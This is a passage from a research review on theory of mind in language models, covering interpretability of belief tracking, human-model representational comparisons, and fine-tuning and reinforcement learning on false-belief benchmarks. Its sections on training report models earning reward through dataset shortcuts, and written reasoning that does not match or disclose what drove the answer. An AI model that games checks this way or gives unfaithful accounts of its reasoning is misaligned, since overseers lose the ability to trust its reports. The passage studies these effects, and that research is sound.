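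OLMo 2 did better than Pythia, but only in its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions and only late in pretraining. Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much text, and the smallest OLMo 2 model failed despite ample training text, so both size and the amount of text seem to matter. During training, the 13-billion version generally got questions about where an object started and ended right before it got questions about where a character would think the object was right. This order makes sense because working out what a character missed requires knowing what happened in the story.

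Its performance on those stories was still uneven. In one, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. After the initial training, the larger OLMo 2 models tended to give the right answer when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the", but not when the sentence was about where he *looks* for it. The 13-billion-parameter model also tended to say that Marta believed the wine was in the old location, although she had moved it herself. It seems to have learned to associate "thinks" with the old location without reliably connecting the belief to what each character saw. Further training on examples and preferences improved its predictions of where a mistaken character would look, but the word "thinks" still biased it toward the old location.

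### A systematic procedure that may not be ours

These studies weaken the idea that language models answer false-belief questions only from memory. Llama-3-70B used labels that work for any names, containers and drinks in the right positions, and Qwen2.5-14B used many of the same heads for a taco truck and a Python list. Memorizing stories and their answers would not explain either result. A model could still have learned a template for this type of story, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that such a template would fit their results if it were abstract enough to cover code.

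The model's procedure may be systematic and still differ from the one people use. Researchers have no comparable step-by-step account of how people answer questions about the restaurant story, so they cannot yet say whether people and the model match at Marr's algorithmic level. Nobody knows whether a reader labels Bob "first" and Carla "second" or pictures the room with both of them in it. Putting Carla's sentence first might not distinguish a reader who pictures the room from the model, because the model's labels work in either order and the reader might also find the questions no harder. Psychologists would need evidence about people's intermediate steps, such as whether they work out Bob's belief while reading or only when someone asks.

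The lookback is also hard to place among the accounts of how people infer mental states. Its use of a sentence about seeing resembles a principle from the theory account, that people know about what they see. But the researchers wrote that principle into the prompt, so the model may only have been following instructions. Nothing in the results suggests simulation, in which the model would predict Bob's choice by using its own way of choosing, but the question was only about what was in a container, so it did not call for a choice.

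That limitation applies to nearly all of this work. The answers are drinks, colours, places or items in a list, and the models have to report what a character believes or, at most, predict where she will go because of that belief. None of the experiments requires a model to infer what somebody wants, or to work backwards from an action to the belief and desire behind it, so they provide no evidence about whether a language model does anything like inverse planning.

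Most of the experiments also test beliefs about facts, not beliefs about other people's beliefs. Steele and colleagues have preliminary results on beliefs about beliefs from single models. When asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks, one model used the same part of the residual stream for the colour as it did for simple beliefs, but a different part to select whose view to report. When Prakash and colleagues put three characters in the restaurant, all three of their models could handle stories in which nobody saw anybody else, but none was consistently right when some characters could see others.

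Most of the models are also small and old by current standards. The strongest models have private weights, so only their developers can patch them. Reasoning models are harder to trace because they may write several paragraphs about Bob and Carla before answering. The final token can then draw on a conclusion already in the text, and a researcher would have to trace how the model reached that conclusion many tokens earlier.

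Prakash and colleagues also used only stories that the model had answered correctly, because they wanted to explain how it succeeds. Their account does not explain why similar models have answered incorrectly when a story involves a transparent bag of popcorn. Such a model might fail to create an internal label for what the character sees, or it might create one but still base its answer on the writing on the bag. Patching could distinguish these possibilities, since supplying the internal label would correct the answer in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

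## Comparing how models and people represent minds

Patching shows what a part of a network does, but no part of a network corresponds to a particular part of a brain. Nothing determines which of the thousands of numbers in a transformer's residual stream should be matched to which neuron. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models match people on static tests of theory of mind, but that there is limited evidence that their representations also match.

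Researchers look for a match between models and people by comparing the relations among mental states instead of how each one is represented. Two maps of Europe can differ in scale and orientation, yet both show Paris nearer to Brussels than to Warsaw. Similarly, if people and a model both represent pride as nearer to shame than to hunger, their representations match in that respect.

### Tables of distances

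Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems using their responses to the same set of items. The responses can be ratings, brain activity or a network's internal state, and the two systems can give different kinds. For each system, the researcher calculates how far apart the responses to each pair of items are, then correlates the two tables of distances. Sahin and colleagues used this method on the attention heads of a single model.

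Suppose people and a model rate four mental states from 0 to 10 on how much each is felt in the body and how much it depends on other people.

| | People: body | People: others | Model: body | Model: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Shame | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Belief | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Hunger | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

The averages are identical, and the eight individual ratings correlate at 0.66, so the model looks fairly human. The distance between two states is the ordinary straight-line distance:

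d = √((difference in body)² + (difference in others)²)

For people, pride and hunger differ by 6 on the first question and 8 on the second, so d = √(36 + 64) = 10.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pride and shame | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Pride and belief | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Pride and hunger | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Shame and belief | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Shame and hunger | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Belief and hunger | 8.1 | 6.3 |

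These two columns correlate at −0.16. People rate pride as similar to shame, while the model rates pride as similar to belief and shame as similar to hunger. Much of the mismatch comes from a single rating. The model gave shame a 7 for body, perhaps because its training text often mentions burning cheeks. If it had given shame a 3, the correlation would be 0.64.

The choice of distance matters just as much. Cosine distance, which many studies use, ignores the size of the ratings and compares only their proportions. People rated pride 3 and 9 and belief 1 and 2, which are far apart by straight-line distance but similar in proportion. Using cosine distance on the same ratings raises the correlation between people and the model from −0.16 to 0.44. A researcher who tries several measures and reports only the best result could find a match in almost any data.

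The choice of items also affects the score. If half were mental states and half were kitchen utensils, any system that could distinguish the two groups would score well, even if it could not tell pride from shame.

Correlations between models and people also have to be judged against a human ceiling, because people disagree with each other and even a perfect model of people would not reach 1. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) estimated this ceiling in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* by comparing random halves of a group of 211 students. The students and several models had answered 40 questions about sentences of six kinds, including sarcastic ones, where the listener has to recognise that the speaker doesn't mean what she says. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at roughly 0.60 to 0.90, depending on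 the kind of sentence, and its distances at roughly 0.50 to 0.85. Whether the second range is good depends on the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.95 to 1.00 in one passage and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. If the lower ceiling is correct, GPT-4 at its best matches people as closely as they match each other. Size did not explain the differences between models, since three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters had similar patterns.

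### The odd one out

People use rating scales differently, and some never go above 7. The odd-one-out method avoids scales by showing three items, called a triplet, and asking which is least like the other two. Given pride, shame and hunger, the people in the example would pick hunger and the model would pick pride. Four items make four triplets, and the people and the model would agree on only one (pride, belief and hunger, where both pick hunger), which is about as many as they would agree on by guessing.

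The method needs only a choice stated in words, so it also works with models whose internal states researchers cannot inspect. Its drawback is the number of triplets, which exceeds a billion for the 1,854 everyday objects in a study by Du and colleagues. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgments from people and two models and fitted a 66-dimensional map to each set of judgments. The models' maps aligned strongly with the human one. But these maps cover objects such as animals and tools, so they do not show how a model represents beliefs and intentions.

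*Representation-Alignment in Theory-of-Mind Tasks Across Language Models and Agents* (Das et al., 2025) applied triplets to stories about false belief, irony and faux pas, testing LLaMA and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The models answered questions about individual stories correctly, but they grouped the stories by similar wording instead of by what the characters believed. This held for plain facts, beliefs and beliefs about beliefs, and R1's reasoning did not reliably help.

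Three stories can illustrate this failure. In the first, Sally doesn't see her chocolate being moved. In the second, she does. In the third, a driver doesn't see a taco truck being moved. Someone who sorts the stories by belief will pick the second as the odd one out, while someone who sorts them by wording will pick the third.

Das et al. go too far in concluding that there is a fundamental gap between human and machine cognition. Both ways of sorting are reasonable, because "least similar" does not specify which kind of similarity counts. People might also put the two chocolate stories together unless told to attend to beliefs, so the conclusion depends on how people sort the same triplets under the same instruction. Sorting by wording also does not show that a model lacks the other grouping, because the model may represent a distinction internally without using it when asked what is similar.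 Many of the heads that Sahin and colleagues traced were used for both a taco truck and a Python list, which have hardly a word in common.

### Which things have minds

Another line of work compares how people and models attribute mental capacities to different beings. Psychologists call this attribution mind perception. Metzgar's slides on work in progress, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, summarise the standard human result. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked about 2,400 people to compare 13 characters on 18 capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions: experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger and joy, and agency, the capacity to plan and act. On scales from 0 to 1, a five-month-old baby scored 0.71 for experience and 0.17 for agency, while God scored 0.20 and 0.80.

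When Metzgar gave the survey to a Llama 2 model without post-training, its answers also produced two dimensions, but these differed from the human ones. One was unrelated to either human dimension. The other correlated with both experience (0.72) and agency (0.50), although with 13 characters, only the correlation with experience was statistically significant.

A 2026 preprint, *Machine Theory of Mind*, did this on a larger scale, with 16 agents and 65 capacities. The agents included a newborn, a chimpanzee, a jellyfish, a zombie, God, Belgium and Coca-Cola. Each prompt contained a statement about one agent and one capacity, to be rated for agreement from 0 to 7. The 1,040 combinations, repeated 178 times, produced 185,120 judgments.

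The models' judgments had a recognisably human structure, but the capacities were less distinct from one another than they are for people. According to the *Supporting Information for Machine Theory of Mind*, a single dimension accounted for 57% of the variation and the next for 15%, so an agent that scored high on one capacity tended to score high on the rest. Some capacities were also grouped differently. Gray and colleagues' experience dimension includes both pain and joy, but in the models' judgments, joy was grouped with emotion and consciousness, while physical pain was grouped with panic, seeing and hearing.

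These differences are suggestive, but some may come from the method. The preprint compared the models with frameworks from earlier human studies, which used other sets of agents and capacities, and 65 statements can split into finer groups than 18 can. Averaging may also have caused some of the compression. For 31% of the combinations, the answers ranged from 0 to 7 across repetitions, and averaging such answers can give an agent a middling score even if none of the individual answers were near the middle. The repetitions make the averages very stable, but they add no new agents, and two capacities can be separated only if some agents have one without the other.

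It is also unclear how closely mind perception is related to inferring what someone believes. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* reports that safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious, also leads them to attribute less mind to animals than people do. Yet a model's tendency to attribute minds to itself and other technology was separable from its theory-of-mind ability, both in its answers and in its internal representations. A model could therefore differ from people in what it judges to have a mind and still follow a false-belief story correctly.

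### Ratings are not internal states

*Machine Theory of Mind* describes its finding as "representational divergence", but the structure comes from numbers that the models wrote in their answers. Ku and colleagues class similarity judgments and error patterns as tools for studying Marr's algorithmic level, and the geometry of a network's activations as a tool for studying the implementation level. The same correlation can therefore support different claims, depending on whether it was computed from judgments or activations.

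*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's outputs reveal its internal geometry, using eight open models and 5,000 common nouns. In one task, the model picked the two words most related to a given word from a list of 16. In the other, it wrote five associations for a given word. The researchers used more than 17 million trials to build a similarity table for each task, then correlated each table with the similarities between the model's internal states for the same words.

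| Source of the similarity table | Correlation with the model's internal states |
|---|---|
| Internal states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own choices from 16 words | 0.43 |
| FastText, built from patterns of word use | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |

A model's choices reveal something about its internal geometry, but other models' internal states reveal much more. How much the choices reveal also depends heavily on the task. Free associations alone reveal no more than FastText, an older system built without access to the model. The geometry itself varies with how the internal states are collected. When the researchers took each word's internal state from ordinary sentences instead of from a prompt about the word, the correlation with the model's choices fell from about 0.46 to 0.35, and the best match moved from early layers to late ones.

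The high figure for other models suggests a further problem, which is that systems trained on similar text can end up with similar geometries without learning to reason alike. People who feel that pride and shame are related write about them in related ways, and a model can learn that pattern from the words. Ramidi and Scharp consider whether the geometry that different systems share belongs to meaning itself or comes from the human bodies, cultures and surroundings behind all the data. They think the evidence does not justify attributing it to meaning itself. The shared human background of the data is enough to make a model's representation of mental states look human.

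Researchers can subtract the similarity that simple word patterns predict. Metzgar is trying a version of this with 224 short sentences, some of which say that a man believes, wants or remembers something, to test whether these mental-state sentences are more alike inside the model than expected from their shared words and grammar. Even if they are, representational similarity analysis (RSA) alone cannot show that the model uses the similarity to answer questions.

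### Neurons and brain scans

The first direct comparison with human neurons looked at selectivity, not geometry. In 2021, researchers recorded from single neurons while people answered questions about others' beliefs. Such recording is a standard step in preparing for neurosurgery, according to Harvard's *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021). Jamali, Williams and Cai then gave closely matched stories to open models of the time (*Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, 2023). In one story, Ned photographs an apple on a tree and leaves before the wind blows it down.

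In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, 49 of 212 neurons (23%) responded differently when another person's belief was true than when it was false. In Falcon-40b, the model with the most such units, at most 6.3% of the units in any layer responded this way. A classifier reading a whole layer of Falcon-40b could distinguish true-belief from false-belief stories 81% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, accuracy across the models fell to 55% on average, so the questions alone did not reveal whether the belief was true or false.

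The resemblance is quite limited, though Jamali and colleagues call it "striking". Any system that registers whether Ned saw the apple fall will have some units that respond differently to the two kinds of story, however the system works. The classifier also reached 67% on the smaller models, which did no better than chance on the false-belief questions, so those models contained the information but didn't use it successfully. The units may also register outdated information of any kind, like the divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues found. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues have since probed belief representations across models of different sizes and training, with control tasks meant to rule out such confounds.

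Later brain comparisons do use geometry, though not yet for beliefs in particular. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) located areas that respond consistently to a concept whether people see it as a sentence, a cloud of words or a picture. The similarity structure of these areas significantly matched that of language models, even where the areas respond only weakly to language. This is evidence that models and brains share structure beyond the processing of words, but the study used general concepts.

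A match with the brain's language areas would be even weaker evidence of theory of mind. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) describes how the language system passes information about mental states to a separate network, which includes the right temporoparietal junction. That network responds when a story mentions someone's thoughts. A model could therefore closely resemble the language areas without resembling the network that works out what Sally thinks, because both the model and the language areas process the words of the Sally-Anne story. A more direct test would be to scan that network while people read many belief stories, then compare the distances between its representations of the stories with the distances between the model's.

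## Training models toward human social inference

Researchers also train models on theory-of-mind questions, usually to raise their scores and sometimes to make their reasoning more like people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on ExploreToM's deliberately difficult stories improved accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The models may have learned to work out what characters believe, or only to predict ExploreToM's answers from patterns in its stories.

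### What the two methods reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. For example, the developer supplies a story, a question and the answer "basket", and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make "basket" more probable. Training on the answer alone doesn't constrain how the model reaches it. Adding written reasoning to the example teaches the model to write similar reasoning before it answers, but the model may still choose its answer in some other way.

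In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses of its own and a program scores them. Most of the studies below use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a model writes eight responses about Sally. Each earns 1 point for the correct layout, and two earn another point for answering "basket". The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two correct responses have an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training makes everything in the correct responses more probable, including the reasoning. But the program checks only the layout and the answer, so a response that works out what Sally saw earns the same reward as one that answers "basket"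 because chocolate belongs in baskets.

### High scores with little reasoning

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3,200 training questions consisted of 1,200 from ExploreToM and 2,000 in the style of Hi-ToM, a set of computer-generated stories in which five characters enter and leave rooms while objects move. The training questions went up to third order, but one of the tests used fourth-order questions, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

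Fine-tuning used answers alone, while reinforcement learning required the model to reason in writing first. The table shows accuracy on the fourth-order questions.

| Parameters | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
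| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Even the smallest trained model did far better than GPT-4o, which scored 46.2%, on questions that most people would find very hard. The smaller models nearly stopped reasoning, however. During reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing long responses, and the long-context version tracked who had seen what.

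Because fine-tuning on answers often matched or beat reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to pass these tests without explicit human-like reasoning. However, a model that writes out no reasoning may still track beliefs internally, as Llama-3-70B did with its lookbacks.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether theory-of-mind skill gained in training carries over to different material. They used reinforcement learning to train seven versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on a different combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM (a set of conversations that people join and leave). None of the combinations helped much on OpenToM, which they had kept out of training. The untrained model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when prompted to reason, and the trained models scored between 56.9%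 and 61.8%.

The skill did not even carry over to a new question format. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its false-belief questions from 27% to 91.5%. But when asked to list which characters in the same kind of conversation knew a piece of information, the trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%.

Their results on Hi-ToM suggest what the model had learned instead.

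| Training questions | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The trained models did best on the questions with the most levels of nested belief, and training on those questions alone nearly halved accuracy on the simplest ones. By contrast, a person who can follow a belief about a belief about a belief should find a single belief easy.

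### Two rules that work without beliefs

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation. They showed a language model sample questions from eight datasets and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They wrote each shortcut as a simple program and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, predicted the answer. Four datasets failed these checks: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi, an older set of stories about moved objects.

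An ExploreToM story that Lu and colleagues reproduce shows how a shortcut can produce the right answer. Brody moves a vintage typewriter to a cardboard box in the back room of a thrift store while Lucas secretly watches. Evelyn and Lucas then come in, and Evelyn moves the typewriter to a plastic storage bin. When asked where Evelyn will search for it, the right answer is the plastic bin, because she put it there. But a program that always names the last container mentioned will also answer "plastic bin". If Evelyn left and Brody put the typewriter back in the box, she would still search the bin, but the program would answer "box".

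This rule correctly answers 72% of ExploreToM's container questions. Combined with a similar rule for questions about rooms, it correctly answers 87% of the dataset, so a model that learned only these two rules would earn the reward most of the time.

The best shortcut for Hi-ToM is to answer with where the object was when the first person named in the question left. This gives the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. In the tangerine story, Oliver is named first, and the tangerine is in the blue pantry when he first leaves the room. The shortcut therefore gives the correct answer, "blue pantry", without using any information about Chloe, Lily or Avery.

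The structure of the stories may explain why more nesting made the questions easier. Suppose five characters leave a room one at a time. A fourth-order question names four of them, so it must include the first or the second to leave. The nested belief stops changing when the earliest of the four leaves, so the answer is where the object was when the first or second character left. The answer to a first-order question could be where the object was at any of the five departures.

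Not every rule that Zhong and colleagues list is a harmful shortcut. On ToMi, one rule answers questions such as "Where is the apple really?" with the object's final container. That is the correct way to answer them, though such questions can't teach a model about beliefs.

### Training without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on data with and without shortcuts. OpenToM and ToMATO, a set of conversations with questions about beliefs, desires and emotions, had both passed their check. They also tried a form of reinforcement learning in which the model had to answer without reasoning first.

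| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning on answers | Reinforcement, no reasoning | Reinforcement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 94.3% |
| Hi-ToM, after training on ExploreToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |

On ExploreToM, all three methods produced nearly perfect scores but made the model worse at Hi-ToM. On the two datasets without known shortcuts, reinforcement learning with reasoning did best. On OpenToM, it tied with fine-tuning at 95% on first-order questions but led by 87.7% to 77.3% on the harder second-order ones. When the researchers changed a few words to reverse the right answer, for example from "like" to "dislike", its accuracy fell by 8 points, compared with 17 for fine-tuning.

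Training the model this way on OpenToM also raised its ToMATO score from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered it to 56.8%. But training on ToMATO itself raised the score to 90%, so most of what the model learned from either dataset seems to have been specific to that dataset.

### Data, scale or test

Differences in training data explain much of the disagreement among the three studies. Model size cannot explain it, because all three trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Lu and colleagues and Sarangi and Salam trained only on datasets that Zhong and colleagues flagged. The studies agree where they overlap. Sarangi and Salam also found that training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM, from 44.4% to 37.1%.

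The choice of test also explains part of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues reported that their models generalised, and based this partly on the 7-billion-parameter model's ToMi score, which rose from 55% to 74% with reinforcement learning and to 81% with fine-tuning. But ToMi stories, much like the training stories, are about people moving objects between containers. OpenToM, by contrast, has longer narratives and includes questions about, for example, how a character feels about what somebody did.

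The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning on clean data is less certain. One reason for doubt is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Lu and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning and found that fine-tuning often did better, while Zhong and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for reinforcement learning and found that it did better. The best rate can differ between methods, so neither comparison was necessarily unfair, but neither rules out the learning rates as an explanation.

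*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on answers with reinforcement learning with free reasoning, using the same rate for both, on Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Across four datasets, fine-tuning averaged 66.7% and reinforcement learning 67.0%. Reinforcement learning did better at four of the five sizes on Hi-ToM, which has shortcuts, and fine-tuning did better at four of the five on OpenToM, which passed the check. This is the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues' account predicts. However, Oh and colleagues used only OpenToM's simplest location questions, where reasoning has less room to help.

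### Prompts that impose a human procedure

Researchers can also tell a model which steps to follow instead of training it. SimToM, which Alex Wilf and colleagues published in 2024, draws on the simulation account and uses two prompts. With the first, the model rewrites the story to include only the events that a character knows about. With the second, it answers the question using the rewritten story. For Sally-Anne, the first step removes the sentence in which Anne moves the chocolate. The basket is then the only location left, so the model can answer without distinguishing belief from fact.

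This resembles how a person simulating Sally has to set aside what only the observer knows. But the researchers chose the procedure, so a higher score shows that it works, not that the model would use it unprompted. The gains can also be small. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, SimToM raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on OpenToM from 46.4% to 49.7%. On questions that required a further inference from a character's belief, it raised first-order accuracy from 55% to 70% but lowered second-order accuracy from 53% to 40%. Rewriting the story from one character's point of view may remove information the model needs to work out what that character thinks someone else believes.

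Other procedures resemble human reasoning less closely. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes PDDL-MIND, which keeps an explicit record of the state of the story, and reports that this method beat ordinary step-by-step prompting in nearly every category of three tests. It still got about 12% of questions wrong, and the paper estimates that about 8% would remain wrong even with perfect tracking. Models therefore seem both to lose track of events and to draw wrong conclusions about beliefs from events they have tracked correctly.

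### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models are already trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Two studies from early 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this training helps the models reason about minds.

De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning makes answers more robust. On their 14 altered stories, Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. They think ordinary models could often solve such problems already but were easily misled by an odd prompt, and that reasoning helps a model find the solution more reliably rather than giving it a new way of thinking about minds.

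*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and found no general advantage for reasoning models over ordinary ones. The table pairs eight of the nine and lists the ordinary model's accuracy first in each pair.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
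| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Models also did worse on Hi-ToM when they reasoned longer. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. Most of R1's wrong answers were very long, most commonly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

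They conclude that prolonged thinking makes models worse at theory of mind. But they also limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, so some of the long responses that failed may have run out of space before giving an answer. Stopping the reasoning early would help in those cases too, because it would leave room for the answer.

Gong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with formal problems but not social ones. Yet *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the characters in a string, found a similar loss from reasoning on a formal task. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without reasoning and 81.9% with it. *OmniToM* (2026) found that more reasoning had no clear effect on inferring mental states. In a small comparison on 21 stories, GPT-5 labelled beliefs correctly 92.0% of the time with low reasoning effort and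 92.5% with medium effort.

The two studies' findings are compatible because their tests make different demands. Most of de Haan and colleagues' stories are short and contain a misleading detail, such as a false label that the character wrote himself. Reasoning gives a model another chance to notice that detail. Hi-ToM stories contain dozens of events and come with fifteen possible answers, so a long chain of reasoning can go wrong in many more places.

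Reasoning can also change which mistakes a model makes. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected on a reworded version of ToMi.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

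With more reasoning effort, o3-mini identified false beliefs almost perfectly but began to attribute them to characters who were not mistaken, so its average score did not change. By contrast, the full version of o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%. A study that used only false-belief stories would have reported a large improvement in o3-mini.

### Written reasoning as evidence of process

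A model's written reasoning can look like a person thinking aloud. De Haan and colleagues noticed that reasoning models sometimes worked out what each character knew before answering, much as SimToM requires, without being told to. This is evidence of a human-like process only if the model's answer depends on its written reasoning and that reasoning describes steps like the ones people take.

Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning is useful. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning that their long-context model had written about fourth-order questions, and its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. Accuracy was still 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence from the reasoning. This shows that another model can use the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model that wrote it did.

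Other results show that a model's written reasoning may not match its answer. In about 15% of the errors that Zhong and colleagues examined, the trained model reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option. Conversely, after training on ExploreToM, the model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, but language models acting as judges rated the logical consistency of its reasoning at 1.0 out of 10, down from 4.5 before training. De Haan and colleagues also cite research by Yanda Chen and others, who found that reasoning models often leave out what influenced their answers.

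A model trained on good reasoning may not use that reasoning. Oh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write short "if–then" rules linking beliefs to actions. In one, if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will make the latte with it. Models trained to imitate a rule followed by the answer averaged 61.4% accuracy, while those trained on the answer alone averaged 66.7%. Models rewarded for writing any "if" rule and then answering correctly averaged 74.2%. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell when the researchers added the smallest models' rules to its prompts. Those rules seem to have helped the models that wrote them for some reason other than their logic, perhaps by keeping the reasoning short.

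Some developers therefore reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *Social-R1* (2026) describes rewards for the structure and content of the written reasoning, and *ZenGen* (2026) includes reinforcement learning with a scoring rubric. Zhong and colleagues tried a simpler reward for correctly stating whose belief the question was about, which raised accuracy on OpenToM from 89.1% to 90.6%. These rewards more tightly constrain what the model writes, but it could still learn to write approved reasoning and choose its answer another way. Researchers could test for this by editing the written reasoning. If they change "Sally did not see the move" to "Sally saw the move" and the model still answers "basket", that sentence did not determine the answer.

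Even an answer that depends on the text may not come from a human-like process. Most adults answer the Sally-Anne question at once and explain their answer only when asked. Models learn from many such explanations, so human-like written reasoning may show only that a model has learned how people justify their answers.

Zhong and colleagues compared the model with people more directly by having three doctoral students mark the sentences needed to determine the answer in 100 stories. In 89% of cases, the marked sentences were all among the three that the trained model attended to most in its last layer. This suggests that the model used relevant information, but without the same figure for the untrained model, we can't tell how much training contributed. The comparison also covers only which sentences people judged important, not how they reached an answer.

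### Training on human process data

All four training studies reward one correct answer to each question. This does not reward a model for becoming more human where people are unsure, disagree or make mistakes. To train for those patterns, researchers would need to record them.

Graded judgments are the easiest to use. Suppose that 70% of people think a friend who hasn't replied is angry and 30% think she is busy. Fine-tuning usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, where p is the probability that the model gives to "angry":

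loss = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 0.93 when p is 0.95, so training moves the model towards the human split. If the developer keeps only the majority answer, the loss is −ln(p), which is lowest when the model is certain that she is angry.

Training a model to reproduce human errors requires a different kind of dataset. Researchers would have to keep the questions that people get wrong and train the model to give people's answers instead of the right ones. They would also need many answers from each person to learn which mistakes the same person tends to make. Street and colleagues' data can show how people divide over a statement, but each person judged only one statement, so the data cannot show whether someone who fails to recognize one false belief also fails to recognize another.

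Response times could help distinguish between processes that lead to the same answers, but it is unclear which measure of a model should correspond to them. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's response time, unlike a person's, was not a reliable guide to its reasoning. The number of reasoning tokens may be a better measure, since it does not depend on how busy the developer's servers are.

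*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on how long people took to decide whether each of 3,000 strings was an English word. The model gave useful estimates for other words. However, it learned to state the times as answers, which does not require it to compute for longer on words that people find hard. A model trained in the same way on false-belief stories might correctly predict that people hesitate over a transparent container, even if it took the same number of steps for every story.

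## Whether human likeness is the right goal

Training a model to reproduce people's hesitations and mistakes would take a lot of data and would make the model worse for many purposes. Whether it is worth doing depends on what people would gain from a machine that infers their mental states the way other people do.

### Agreement in new situations

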